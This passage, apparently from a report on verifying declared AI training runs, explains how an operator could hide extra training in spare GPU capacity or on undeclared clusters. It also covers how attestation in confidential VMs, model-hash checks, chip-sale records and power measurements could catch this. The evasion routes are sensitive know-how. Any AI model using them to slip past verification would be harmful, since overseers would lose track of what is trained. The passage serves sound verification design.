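An operator could hide a second training run in spare capacity. The example run uses about 40% of its GPUs' peak speed. If the operator secretly raised this to 44% with better software, it could produce the same declared model on time and use the difference to train a 7-billion-parameter model on another 2.5 trillion tokens. Replaying the declared run wouldn't reveal the second one, but attestation could if every GPU were locked into a CVM whose measured software did only the declared run.

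Attestation doesn't cover machines outside the system. A developer could train a model on an undeclared cluster, use it to write training examples, and include those examples in the declared dataset. The developer could also train the final weights further on other machines. A verifier could detect this further training by comparing the hash of the served model with the last record, but only if someone attests the model in service. To detect undeclared clusters, a verifier needs other evidence, such as records of chip sales, inspections or measurements of power use.
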